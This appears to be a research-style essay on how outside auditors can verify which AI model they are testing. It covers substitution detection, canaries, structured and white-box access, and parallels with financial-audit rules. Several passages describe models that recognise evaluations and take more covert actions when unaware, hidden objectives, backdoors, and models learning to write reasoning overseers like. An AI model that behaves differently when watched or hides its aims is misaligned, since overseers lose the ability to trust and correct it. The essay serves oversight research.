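The method can also estimate how much traffic goes to a substitute. If the genuine model returns 7 in 60% of its answers, a known substitute returns it in 20%, and the endpoint returns it in 52%, the best estimate is that the substitute answers one request in five. This assumes that the provider chooses at random which requests go to the substitute. A provider that recognises the five questions could send them all to the genuine model and use the substitute for everything else.

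An alarm from one of these tests also doesn't identify the cause. Miao and colleagues found that, even with the weights unchanged, a small change of settings could set off the test for some models, and so could a hidden instruction or an added search tool. Passing is also weak evidence. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used Gao's test on unofficial resellers, warns that a pass does not certify that the provider is serving the model faithfully, because the test covers only the sampled answers.

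This is a serious limitation in a safety audit. If a developer left the weights alone but added a filter that removed dangerous biology from the auditor's answers, the auditor would find no difference by asking for random numbers, however many times they asked. An equality test also can't catch the soft manipulation that Chou and colleagues describe, in which a developer picks a convenient model from many, because the auditor and the customers get the same model.

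### What the theory says about clever questions

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) show in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* that an auditor often can't make manipulation harder by choosing its questions well. They imagine a company that answers an audit honestly and changes its model afterwards. The auditor can repeat its old questions, so the new model must give the same answers to those, but it can answer all other questions differently.

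The auditor wants to know how much the model's unfairness could change without breaking this rule. Unfairness is again the gap between two groups' approval rates, which can be anywhere from −1 to 1, so the widest possible range is 2. If the model is flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers, the range that remains after the audit is

2 − (share of group A that the auditor tested + share of group B that it tested)

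An auditor who tests 10% of each group therefore leaves a range of 1.8, almost as wide as before. A sophisticated search for people to test does no better than a random sample with the same number from each group, because one person's answer puts no limit on anyone else's. In experiments on three datasets, Godinot and colleagues found that more flexible models left more room for manipulation. On two of the datasets, the most flexible models left almost the full range.

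The theorem covers yes-or-no decisions about a finite set of people and this one measure of unfairness. It assumes that the company answers truthfully, so it doesn't cover a developer that alters its answers during the audit. Random testing is still useful, because a large sample gives a good estimate of unfairness for the model that answered, but it can't guarantee anything about the next model. The same worry seems to apply to language models, because they are extremely flexible and an auditor can try only a tiny fraction of possible prompts, but the proof doesn't cover them.

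*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) considers a company that lies during the audit. The company recognises every audit question, sees them all at once and changes some answers to look fair. To defend against this, the auditor collects cases whose correct answers it already knows, such as posts that a moderation system ought to allow. The auditor accepts the company's answers only if they look fair and contain few enough errors on the known cases.

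If the company knows which sets of answers the auditor would find believable, the defence fails whenever one of those sets is also fair, because the company can give those answers. Public datasets therefore give no protection. With a private dataset, the company has to guess. Its best approach is to change as few answers as it can, and the auditor catches it if the changes still produce too many errors.

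Altered answers are easier to detect when the task is easy, because honest models make few mistakes and the alterations stand out. On a hard task, they look like ordinary errors. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues found that companies could often hide a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points between two groups. When the task was to tell whether a celebrity in a photograph was smiling, the gap they could hide shrank to zero as the researchers raised the number of questions from 100 to 5,000. In the other three cases, some unfairness stayed hidden however many questions the auditor asked.

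The formula for the chance of detection assumes that an honest model always passes the accuracy check and that the auditor has no reason to think one passing model is more likely than another. Like the earlier theorem, the formula covers yes-or-no decisions, and it doesn't cover changes made after the audit.

A private answer key is less useful in tests of dangerous abilities, where a dishonest developer would want its model to fail. An incapable model would also give wrong answers, so the key wouldn't expose the developer. The auditor would need independent knowledge of how well the model should do, perhaps from harmless tasks that need similar skills. A model that solves hard problems in ordinary virology but fails much easier dangerous ones would deserve a closer look, though the developer might have removed dangerous material from its training data for good reasons.

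### Undisclosed accounts

Hiding the auditor's identity is a more direct defence, and a case from advertising shows why it matters. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* recounts a 2025 Reuters report that Meta had monitored the keywords and celebrity names Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements in its public ad library. Meta then ran the same searches and deleted what it found, so the regulators saw fewer scams without Meta having to check all its advertisers.

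Once a model is public, an auditor can open ordinary accounts that the developer can't trace to the auditor and compare the answers from those accounts with answers from the official audit key. The settings have to match, because auditors often have some filters switched off. Harmless prompts that no filter should affect could reveal that the audit key and the public accounts use different checkpoints. To look for a rule that applies only to dangerous subjects, the auditor could ask for a second official key with the same settings as customers. Any difference between the answers from that key and those from an undisclosed account, including on dangerous prompts, would need an explanation.

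A provider can still recognize an auditor by the questions. Cai and colleagues point out that it can look for exact copies of known test questions or for prompts with a similar meaning. An auditor can make this harder by rewording questions, spreading them over several weeks and accounts, and mixing them with ordinary requests for help with code or email. These measures don't help if the auditor uses the official audit key, because it identifies every request as part of the audit.

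If an auditor tests the model through undisclosed accounts, the developer may suspend an account that keeps asking about pathogens, and its terms of use may forbid the questions. The auditor could address this in advance by getting the developer to allow such accounts without telling it which ones they are.

### Secret test items

Auditors can also include questions for which they already have a trustworthy answer, perhaps from an undisclosed account, and check whether the official endpoint gives the same one. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits* calls these canaries. If a company alters *m* of *n* answers, and each of *k* canaries has a probability *q* of going unrecognised, the chance of catching at least one altered canary is

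1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)^*k*

A few canaries don't help much against a careful company. In a test of 400 people, 200 from each group, a company can hide one percentage point of unfairness by altering two answers. If *q* is 0.8, five canaries would catch this about 2% of the time, and 50 canaries about 18%.

The paper's solution is to make the company alter more answers. The company first answers a much larger set of questions, say 2,000, and commits to the answers cryptographically. The auditor then retrieves 400 of them using private information retrieval, a technique for fetching records from a database without its owner learning which ones. Since the company doesn't know which 400 the auditor will retrieve, it has to make all 2,000 look fair. In the experiments, this often roughly doubled the chance of detection, and the retrieval took seconds at most. But when one group was very small, the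 auditor rarely caught the company, even with 50 canaries.

The method protects against changes aimed at particular questions. But a developer that wanted its model to seem bad at hacking could give weak answers to all 2,000 questions, and hiding the final selection would not prevent this. The auditor could detect the change only by comparing the answers with trustworthy ones from another source.

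### Testing again after release

A one-time audit can't detect later changes, so the auditor should keep its prompts and the model's answers and repeat the test. Repeat testing has become cheap. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) compares the probabilities an endpoint gives to the first token of its answer with earlier readings. This method can detect a single step of fine-tuning at a thousandth of the cost of other methods. The researchers monitored hundreds of endpoints and found dozens of unexplained shifts.

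Many endpoints don't reveal token probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works without them. It uses prompts for which two tokens are tied as the most likely answer. A tiny change to the model can break the tie, and the auditor can then see the difference in the output text. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier ones and performs as well as the best methods that use probabilities.

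An auditor could run such a check every day and repeat the expensive safety tests only when something changes. It should still repeat some of them on a schedule, because a new filter for dangerous subjects might not change the answers to the daily prompts. Most changes will probably be made for legitimate reasons, but after any change, the old audit may no longer describe the product.

### Why unreleased closed models are hardest

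Almost all the tests in this field are designed to catch resellers. *KBF* (2026), which tests how models recall numerical facts, says that such an audit starts from an official endpoint that the auditor can query. That endpoint belongs to the developer, so the audit relies on trusting the developer. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) instead needs an authentic copy of the model on the auditor's own machines, which limits it to open models. An auditor of an unreleased closed model has neither a copy nor an official endpoint independent of the one under suspicion.

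An auditor can't use undisclosed accounts to test such a model, and canaries are much less useful when the answers can't be trusted. More queries can't make up for this. In an experiment with small yes-or-no classifiers, Goyal and colleagues found that an auditor who saw only the final answers did no better than chance at spotting swapped ones, however much data or computing power it had, but that access to the models' internals helped.

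An auditor can still compare the endpoint's answers with its earlier ones, to check that the developer doesn't change the model during the audit. Auditors testing the same unreleased model could also exchange results on a few harmless prompts. This would reveal a developer that gave them different versions, though not one that gave them all the same altered version. The developer would have to allow the exchange, since a contract may treat the model's outputs as confidential.

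The auditor can also store a fingerprint of the model before release and compare it with one taken from the public version. At the prices Miao and colleagues report, 5,000 answers cost at most about a dollar. A match would be good evidence that the auditor had tested the released weights, or something very close to them. A mismatch would be harder to interpret, because the developer may have made legitimate late changes. The auditor could then ask the developer for the later checkpoint and a record of what changed.

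This comparison comes too late to affect the decision to release the model. It's also impossible for internal-only models and versions without safeguards, because neither reaches the public. For those, evidence of which model answered has to come from the developer's own systems, such as a cryptographic statement from the chip that ran the model.

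## How much does deeper access help?

Researchers have proposed several ways for a developer to give auditors more than black-box access without handing over the weights, and a few experiments have measured how much the extra access helps.

### Proposals for structured access

A developer that publishes its model's weights lets anyone study the model, but it also lets anyone misuse it and can't take the weights back. In 2022, Toby Shevlane proposed structured access through an interface as an alternative. *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a post from the Centre for the Governance of AI, suggests special logins that give researchers deeper access than paying customers get. It also suggests that a neutral third party could decide which uses to allow, a decision that OpenAI made itself for its early model GPT-3. Developers have since adopted the special logins, but they still make most of the decisions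 about use themselves.

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, asked what such an interface should offer to give researchers only the minimum access their work requires. They distinguish sampling from the model (getting answers and controlling how it selects words), inspecting its internals, fine-tuning it, and modifying it in other ways. An auditor who wants to know whether a model recognises a test may need to inspect activations without changing them, so the developer could leave the other functions off. But someone has to know in advance which functions an audit will need, and Bucknall and Trager found little clarity about which would be most useful.

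Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that auditors should get much more than the minimum access, because there are far too many possible inputs to test. Querying a model can reveal failures but can't show that there are none. Suppose an auditor suspects that a model changes its answers to please conservative or liberal users. With white-box access, the auditor can train a classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's activations. If the classifier fails, the model probably can't tailor its answers in this way. A capable model's activations almost certainly carry information about what its user has said, so this test would rarely rule out the fault. But it shows how internals can provide evidence that a fault is absent, which answers alone can't do.

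In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels intended to match three standards in the EU's code of practice. They count information and time as parts of access, because auditors usually need more time to use deeper access.

- **Level 1** is black-box access to several checkpoints, including versions without trained refusals. The auditor can read the raw reasoning and switch the filters off, and the developer describes its safeguards. The auditor gets at least 20 working days.
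- **Level 2** adds unfiltered fine-tuning, token probabilities, control over how the model picks its words, and a detailed description of how the developer ran its own tests.
- **Level 3** adds activations and gradients, which show how a small change to an input or a weight would alter the output. The auditor also gets the developer's full test reports, a detailed breakdown of the training data, and more than 20 working days.

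Charnock and colleagues suggest Level 1 for minor updates, Level 2 for large jumps in ability, and Level 3 when the decision to release a model depends on the audit. Some auditors have not received even Level 1 access. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. When Charnock and colleagues wrote, they knew of no outside auditor who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

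Hurel and colleagues examined access from the developer's side in May 2026. Their matrix covers eight kinds of access, from sending queries to using the servers that run the model, and rates each as a low, medium or high risk for seven security problems and for weaponisation, meaning use of the model to cause real harm. They based the ratings on published research, reported incidents and workshops with experts, and call them indicative. A high rating means an attack would be much harder without that kind of access, so it is a poor measure of how likely the attack is.

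Querying a model is rated high for one risk, bypassing its safeguards. Reading its internals is rated high for two, theft and accidental exposure. Changing its internals is rated high for four, the most of any row: tampering, bypassing safeguards, weaponisation, and access that continues after it should have ended.

Fine-tuning falls in that last row, yet Charnock and colleagues include it in Level 2, which they think is unlikely to pose significant security risks. They disagree less than it seems, because Hurel and colleagues don't adjust their ratings for safeguards, whereas Charnock and colleagues assume that developers will use them. For example, a developer can let an auditor fine-tune a separate copy of the model in a sandbox and delete it afterwards, so the changes never reach customers.

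| Proposal | What the auditor receives | What the developer keeps | Main risk it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shevlane's idea, as presented by GovAI | A login with deeper access than customers have | The weights, and decisions about use unless it delegates them | Misuse of published weights |
| Bucknall and Trager | Only the functions that the research needs | The weights and all other functions | Spread of dangerous abilities |
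| Casper and colleagues | Any white-box method, plus code, documents and data | The only copy of the weights | Weak audits and theft of the weights |
| Charnock and colleagues | One of three packages of access, information and time | Full access to the internals, below Level 3 | Dangerous abilities that auditors miss |
| Hurel and colleagues | Access chosen to suit the test and its risks | Technical control of the test environment | Theft, tampering and five other security problems |

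### Anthropic's auditing game

All these proposals are based on the assumption that auditors will learn more with deeper access. Anthropic tested this assumption in 2025 with an auditing game, in which teams searched a model for a hidden objective. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the weights and training data found the objective, while the team that could only query the model did not.

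This is good evidence that access can decide the result of an audit, but it doesn't show which part of the access mattered. Training data can contain direct clues to what a model has learned, so searching the data might be enough without studying the weights. A developer could allow such a search without exposing the model's internals. Teams also differ in skill and luck, so a game like this is only a rough measure of how much access helps.

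### Trading access for queries and computing power

Goyal and colleagues measured the effects of different resources separately. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do the auditor's job, and gave them different amounts of three things:

- **Access** began with the model's final answer. The next step added its raw scores or word probabilities, and further steps added its hidden layers, the intermediate stages of its calculation, starting with the one nearest the output.
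- **Data** was the number of queries or transcripts the auditor had.
- **Computing power** was the number of adjustable parameters in the probe.

They ran every combination 64 times with different random choices, on three tasks.

The first task was to estimate a model's fairness gap between two groups, which is a difference between averages of the model's outputs. The audited models were 1,650 small classifiers with five inputs. More computing power reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. For all but the smallest probes, more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10. Seeing inside the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03, since an auditor who sees the outputs already has the right information and mainly needs more of it. With 100 queries and a large probe, the final predictions alone gave quite an accurate estimate.

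In the second task, a dishonest developer answered some queries with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues chose a similar input that the model classified the opposite way with about the same confidence, so the false answer looked plausible. They used 1,500 small classifiers and scored each probe by how often it gave a random swapped answer a higher suspicion score than a random honest one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect probe scores 1.

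The probes scored about 0.5 when they were given only the final answers. Averaged over all amounts of data and computing power, the raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. These gains bring the average to about 0.69. Given one swapped and one honest answer, a probe with that score would mistake the honest one for the swapped one 31% of the time. Auditors with more queries did better than this average, though the benefit levelled off at around 100 queries per model.

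The layer nearest the input probably helps because it keeps details of the input that later layers lose. An auditor who also had that layer's weights could do without a probe, because they could calculate what the layer should produce for their own query and compare this with what the developer supplied.

The third task used four language models with public weights, from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba. Each model was instructed either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and the probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions. Adding access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the detection score by 0.13 on average, and each additional layer added 0.01 or less. With this one layer and 100 transcripts, the probes scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 they scored with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. With the layer and 3,000 transcripts, they scored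 0.98. Making a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

If one layer provides most of the benefit, a developer might be able to satisfy an auditor without revealing much about the model's design. Goyal and colleagues even compressed each layer to 256 numbers before passing it to the probe. But the benefit varied between models. Probes given only the text of the replies scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on the Mistral model. Deeper layers of the Mistral model also kept providing useful information. A minimum access rule based on tests of Gemma could therefore give an auditor of the Mistral model too little access.

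The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With full access and the most data, they averaged 0.99 on familiar lies and 0.67 on new ones. In one new setting, where a model lied by choosing a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions, the probes did no better than guessing, scoring 0.49 for Meta's Llama and 0.47 for Mistral. Extra access or extra data sometimes made detection of new lies worse. One likely reason is that the probes had partly learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie, which are missing when a model lies without being told to. This is a serious problem for audits of deception, because an auditor looking for a hidden aim doesn't know in advance what the lies will be like.

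Goyal and colleagues conclude that auditors can sometimes trade one resource for another. Charnock and colleagues are more doubtful about trading one kind of access for another. They point out that backdoors, hidden behaviours triggered by a specific cue, are very hard to find by querying, even for an auditor who has the full training data. Both positions seem right for the problems they describe, since an auditor can estimate an average with enough queries but can't reliably find a rare trigger with any realistic number of them.

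The figures may not apply to frontier models, since the first two tasks used tiny classifiers and the third tested only one kind of audit. They are also minimums, because a better method might get more out of the same access. The probes never had access to the weights or the training data, and their questions couldn't depend on earlier answers.

### What fine-tuning adds

Goyal and colleagues' probes could only observe a model, but an auditor with fine-tuning access can change it and test it again. This is useful because training a model to refuse dangerous requests often hides an ability without removing it. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which further training on a small number of harmful examples almost completely undid a model's safeguards.

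If a model suddenly improves after fine-tuning on only a few examples, none of which contained the answers, it probably had the ability already. If the auditor trained it for a long time on detailed instructions, it may have learned something new. The auditor can check by giving a weaker model the same training. If the weaker model improves just as much, the ability probably came from the examples.

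Fine-tuning is especially relevant when customers can fine-tune the model too, because the auditor is then testing what any customer could do. With Level 2 access, auditors supply their own training examples, and with Level 3 they can also define what the training rewards, which lets them search more precisely for hidden behaviour.

A failed attempt to bring out an ability is much weaker evidence than a successful one. Casper and colleagues note that finding good fine-tuning settings can take weeks or months, so auditors work more efficiently if they start from the developer's code. But the developer's settings may suit its own products better than the auditor's test, and an auditor with 20 working days has little time to check.

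### What the auditor can do without the weights

Full white-box access lets an auditor copy the weights. Casper and colleagues' de facto white-box access prevents copying but permits every other white-box technique on their list. Someone who stole the auditor's login could misuse the interface until the developer noticed, but would have no copy of the model to run elsewhere afterward.

A badly designed interface can still leak weights. A neural network multiplies each activation by a weight before passing it on, so anyone who knows the activation and the product can divide the product by the activation to get the weight. The developer therefore has to be able to object to some requests, and Casper and colleagues want a process for adjudicating these objections. Without one, a developer could cite security to refuse requests that were merely inconvenient.

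Another approach gives the auditor a mock version of the model and its data. The auditor can examine the mock version freely, then write and submit tests for the developer to run on the real model. This allows more original tests than a fixed menu of functions, but it's less suited to following up surprising results because each new test requires another submission.

Auditors can also partly work around missing gradients by developing attacks on open models and then trying them on the closed one, which requires only an ordinary endpoint. Casper and colleagues report that researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way. But an attack that fails to transfer shows little, since a similar one designed for the closed model might work.

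### Apollo's case for white-box access

Deeper access has become more urgent now that some models recognise tests. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), published in May with the auditing institute AVERI, argues that evaluators should now assume that a model may know it is being tested and that this affects every black-box result.

The clearest evidence comes from an experiment by Apollo and OpenAI on the reasoning model o3. When the researchers removed passages in which o3 speculated about being tested, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Because they changed the reasoning themselves, they could show that it affected the behaviour. An ordinary endpoint doesn't allow this, but the experiment required only the ability to edit the model's reasoning, not access to its activations.

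Most of the evidence that access to activations helps comes from Anthropic's own research. In tests of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found evaluation awareness in the written reasoning 0.8% of the time, and signs of unwritten awareness in the activations 6.5% of the time. An auditor who could only read the reasoning would have missed most of these cases. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with being tested, in Mythos Preview and in Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour increased. These results are worrying, but the 6.5% figure depends on detectors that may make mistakes, and Goyal and colleagues' results show how badly a detector can perform in unfamiliar conditions. These possible errors are another reason to let outsiders repeat the work.

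At minimum, Apollo wants evaluators to have access to the model's raw reasoning and activations, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, and all relevant tools. If a developer can suppress a model's awareness of being tested, Apollo wants outside evaluators to have an endpoint that does the same. More generally, it proposes that outsiders get any kind of access the developer used for its own tests, unless the developer can show that the outsiders don't need it.

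Parity is probably the easiest of these demands to meet, because the developer has already built the tools. It also prevents a developer from publicly relying on evidence that no outsider could reproduce. But a developer that never examines activations would not have to give auditors access to them, and parity might even discourage it from examining them.

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (July 2026) extended the argument to training. A model might show signs of scheming halfway through training and hide them by the end. Apollo therefore wants outsiders to test intermediate checkpoints, inspect training data, and review how staff responded to warning signs. For example, staff might respond to alarming reasoning by training the model on examples of more acceptable reasoning. Each correction may be sensible, but after many of them the model might only have learned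 to write reasoning that staff like. An auditor who saw only the final model would not know how often staff had made these corrections.

This work can run alongside training, so unlike a test of the final checkpoint, it needn't delay a release. Apollo admits that nobody yet knows how much correction of this kind is too much.

### Security objections and replies

Developers worry that auditors with deeper access could leak more, deliberately or by accident. In the most relevant incident that Hurel and colleagues describe, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and someone published the full weights on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. If Meta had offered an interface instead, the researchers would have had no copies to leak.

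Other incidents did not involve auditors. In 2025, OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have copied abilities from its models by sending them large numbers of queries, something any customer could attempt. American prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI data centres. Casper and colleagues think that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because developers regularly recruit researchers from their competitors.

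Apollo divides a developer's secrets into two kinds that need different protection. Training data and raw reasoning are valuable mainly in bulk, so the developer can protect them by having auditors work on its own machines and limiting how much data leaves those machines. A detail of the model's design may fit in a single sentence, and network controls can't stop an auditor from remembering it. Developers mostly have to rely on confidentiality agreements to protect such details.

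Developers can also reduce what an auditor needs to learn. Apollo suggests starting with an old training run, whose secrets have lost some of their value, or with the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave differently. The auditor could instead write instructions for grading the training data, and the developer could run them and return only the scores. Apollo doubts this would be enough, because auditors would almost certainly need to see some raw data to write good instructions.

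Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors do the most sensitive work in a secure room on the developer's premises. They compare this to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear sites. Hurel and colleagues recommend logins that expire automatically, computers that block exports, and logs of each session. They make the developer responsible for every technical control on their list.

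These controls protect the developer well, but session logs can expose the auditor's test questions. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne therefore argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) that security should protect both sides. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) likewise include safeguards for evaluators in their proposals for remote testing. One possible safeguard for both sides is a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer designed so that even its operator can't read the data inside. Charnock and colleagues say that such tools must become more efficient and less burdensome before developers can rely on them at scale. Enclaves, for example, still require all parties to be online at once.

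### Genuine material from the wrong model

In all of these arrangements except a full copy of the weights, the developer's own software produces what the auditor sees. Goyal and colleagues argue that deeper access makes deception harder, because faking many layers of activations is harder than changing one answer. They add that an auditor would need a sophisticated probe and many samples to notice faked activations.

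But a developer could mislead the auditor without faking any activations, by connecting the interface to a safer checkpoint. The layers would be consistent with each other because they all came from one real model. The gradients would be correct, fine-tuning would work normally, and even the check on the first layer's weights would succeed, since the weights would belong to the same checkpoint. The auditor could learn in great detail how that model works and still not know whether it is the one the developer uses or sells.

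## How do financial auditors treat evidence supplied by the client?

Financial auditors, like AI auditors who rely on the developer's access and tools, work mostly from material that the client supplies. The ledgers are on the client's computers, and the client's staff explain them. A careful fraud can leave records that are fully consistent with each other, as the activations of a substituted checkpoint would be. Accountants have dealt with this problem for far longer than AI auditors have. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies, sets detailed rules for handling it.

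### Ranking the evidence

The PCAOB's audit evidence standard, *AS 1105*, ranks evidence mainly by its source and how it reached the auditor. A knowledgeable source outside the company is generally more reliable than one inside it. Evidence the auditor obtains directly is better than evidence received through someone else, and an original document is better than a copy. The company's own records are more reliable if the company has effective controls over them, such as limits on who can change an entry.

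Auditors can't make up for weak evidence by collecting more of it. A thousand bank statements printed by the client are little better than ten, and the same is true of clean answers from a model the developer has substituted for the one being audited.

Employees' statements alone are never enough to support a financial auditor's conclusion about an important claim. AI auditors face the same problem. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report drew on a survey of 16 staff in its section on AI systems doing AI research, and METR found that the evidence did not adequately support the section's conclusion. The PCAOB also warns auditors that people may follow a procedure differently when someone is watching, which is similar to evaluation awareness in AI models.

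### Testing the company's own records

An auditor can't avoid using the company's records, so the PCAOB requires the auditor to test whether they are accurate and complete, or to test the controls meant to keep them so. Accuracy and completeness need checks that run in opposite directions. To find invented sales, the auditor starts from the ledger and looks for proof that each sale happened, such as a delivery record. To find hidden debts, the auditor has to start elsewhere, perhaps with payments the company made after year-end, and check whether the ledger contains the matching debts.

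The Hugging Face investigators ran this kind of completeness test when they traced messages from the agents' board back to transcripts. Completeness is usually the bigger worry in a safety audit, because a developer gains more by leaving out a bad run than by inventing one.

It also matters who picks the items. If 5% of a ledger's entries were false, a random sample of 60 would miss all of them only about 5% of the time, so a clean sample is fairly strong evidence. This calculation doesn't apply if the company chose the 60 entries. Even when the auditor picks entries because they are suspicious or very large, the PCAOB does not allow the auditor to project the results to the rest of the ledger. Under this rule, the 80 transcripts that OpenAI first selected could show that certain things had happened, but not how common they were.

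Some of the records a client supplies come from third parties, such as a bank statement that the client forwards as a PDF. The auditor must find out where the client got the file and what the client did to it, and then test either the file for changes or the client's controls over such files. According to the PCAOB (2025), this new rule applies to audits of fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025.

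The PCAOB expects auditors to respond to signs of forgery, though not to be experts in it. If two pieces of evidence conflict, the auditor must do whatever work is needed to resolve the conflict. The Hugging Face investigators had no chance to do this with OpenAI's technical report.

### One bank confirmation, step by step

Cash is the easiest case, because a bank knows how much money the company has on deposit and usually has no reason to lie about it. If a company's ledger shows $40 million in one account, the PCAOB's *AS 2310* requires the auditor to ask the bank to confirm the balance or to look directly at the bank's own records.

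1. The auditor, not the company, chooses the account, after learning how the company manages its cash and what arrangements it has with banks.
2. The auditor finds someone at the bank who would know the balance, and checks that the address is right. If the company supplied a false address, every later step could go smoothly and still produce a forged answer.
3. The auditor writes the request. It can state the $40 million and ask whether the bank agrees, or it can leave the amount blank. A blank form may give better evidence, because the bank has to look up the figure, but fewer recipients reply. The auditor should also consider asking about loans and guarantees, which the company might have left out of its books.
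4. The auditor sends the request straight to the bank. An electronic service can carry it, but only if the service has working protections against interception and the company has no power to override them, for example as the service's owner.
5. The bank replies straight to the auditor. If it sends the reply to the company by mistake, the auditor asks it to send the reply again. A telephone call alone doesn't count as a response.
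6. The auditor looks for signs of tampering, such as a reply from a different address, a missing signature, or no trace of the original request.
7. If the bank reports $37 million, the auditor investigates the difference. The company might have recorded a deposit that hadn't yet reached the bank, or it might have invented $3 million.

If no reliable reply arrives, the auditor needs to get the evidence another way, such as by viewing the account on the bank's secure website. The auditor must also consider how the lack of a reliable reply affects their assessment of the risk of fraud.

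Auditors sometimes send a "negative" request, which asks the recipient to reply only if they disagree with a stated figure. Silence could mean that the figure is right or that nobody read the request, so the PCAOB does not accept negative requests alone as sufficient evidence.

When the PCAOB rewrote the standard, its notice in the Federal Register (2023) mentioned continued problems found in its inspections, as well as enforcement cases against auditors who had failed to keep control of the process. Inspectors had also found auditors who did nothing to verify where electronic replies came from.

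### Parmalat and Wirecard

The Italian dairy company Parmalat claimed that Bonlat, a subsidiary in the Cayman Islands, had about €3.95 billion at Bank of America. Bonlat's auditor, the Italian arm of Grant Thornton, accepted a letter on the bank's letterhead as confirmation of the balance. The auditor had reportedly sent its request through Parmalat's own mail, which gave the company the chance to intercept it and write the answer. In December 2003, Bank of America denied issuing the letter and said the account did not exist. Parmalat collapsed within days. Grant Thornton said it was a victim of the fraud.

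The letter looked like the best kind of evidence, an original document from an independent bank. But if the request did go through Parmalat's mail, the auditor had no good reason to believe the bank had ever seen it.

Wirecard, a German payments company, claimed to have €1.9 billion, about a quarter of its total assets, in accounts that trustees managed on its behalf. The Financial Times reported in 2020 that between 2016 and 2018 Wirecard's auditor, EY, had not asked OCBC, the Singapore bank supposedly holding much of the cash, to confirm the balances directly. EY had relied instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee.

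For the 2019 accounts, Wirecard said that a new trustee held the money at two banks in the Philippines. In June 2020 both banks said that Wirecard was not their client and that the documents describing the bank accounts were false. EY refused to approve the 2019 accounts. Wirecard admitted that the money probably did not exist and filed for insolvency a week after first disclosing the problem.

BDO, one of the Philippine banks, said that an employee had apparently falsified a certificate. A document can come from a bank employee and still be false. AS 2310 addresses part of this risk by directing auditors to consider whether the person confirming a balance has a motive to mislead. But an auditor may not know that a bank employee is dishonest, so the best protection is to contact the bank through a second channel that neither the client nor that employee chose.

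An AI auditor who receives a checkpoint's identity, test history and transcripts through the developer's systems is in a similar position to Bonlat's auditor. The material might all be genuine, but any document used to confirm that also came through the developer's systems, so the auditor learns little from finding that the documents agree.

### When the auditor can't get the evidence

A scope limitation is a restriction that stops auditors from gathering the evidence they need. The client may impose it, or it may have a more innocent cause, such as poor records or an auditor appointed too late to watch the stock count. Under the PCAOB's *AS 3105*, the auditor first judges how much the missing evidence could matter.

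If the missing evidence could have an important but contained effect on the accounts, the auditor can give a qualified opinion, which states that the accounts are fair "except for" whatever that evidence might have changed. If the auditor can't form a view of the accounts as a whole, they should issue a disclaimer, which states that they give no opinion. The auditor should ordinarily also disclaim when the client has significantly restricted the work. A disclaimer differs from an adverse opinion, in which the auditor has enough evidence and concludes that the accounts are wrong.

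When an auditor gives a qualified opinion because their work was restricted, the PCAOB requires the opinion to make an exception for the possible effects on the accounts. The auditor may not write merely "except for the limitation on our work". If the auditor couldn't examine a foreign subsidiary, for example, readers need to know that the reported profit might be wrong, as well as that the work was limited. The auditor must also explain the restriction in the audit report instead of leaving it to the client's notes.

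The international standard, *ISA 705 (Revised)*, recognises the same qualified, adverse and disclaimed opinions. If management restricts the work after the audit has begun, the auditor asks it to lift the restriction, raises any refusal with the board and looks for other evidence. If evidence is still missing and the possible effect on the accounts is serious and widespread, the auditor withdraws where this is practical and legal, and otherwise declines to give an opinion.

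A client can also narrow an audit without causing a scope limitation. Under AS 3105, an auditor may agree to report on the balance sheet alone. If the auditor has full access to the information behind it, the PCAOB treats this as an audit with a limited objective, and the auditor can give a clean opinion on the balance sheet.

This distinction is useful for AI audits. The seven agreed questions about the Hugging Face attack look more like a limited objective. But OpenAI also chose to go ahead without the broader datasets the investigators had proposed, which was a scope limitation until the third visit. Readers of company accounts know what a balance sheet leaves out because every company publishes the same few statements. AI audits, however, have no standard set of questions, so their readers may not notice which ones are missing.

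### The Gujarat experiment

Wirecard chose and paid EY, as companies normally do with their auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested what happens when this arrangement changes. Gujarat required certain factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. An auditor who reported too much pollution risked losing the client.

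The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 factories and randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years. The other factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Under the new rules:

- the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random;
- auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund;
- engineers returned to some factories, without warning the auditors, to repeat a random sample of the measurements;
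- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

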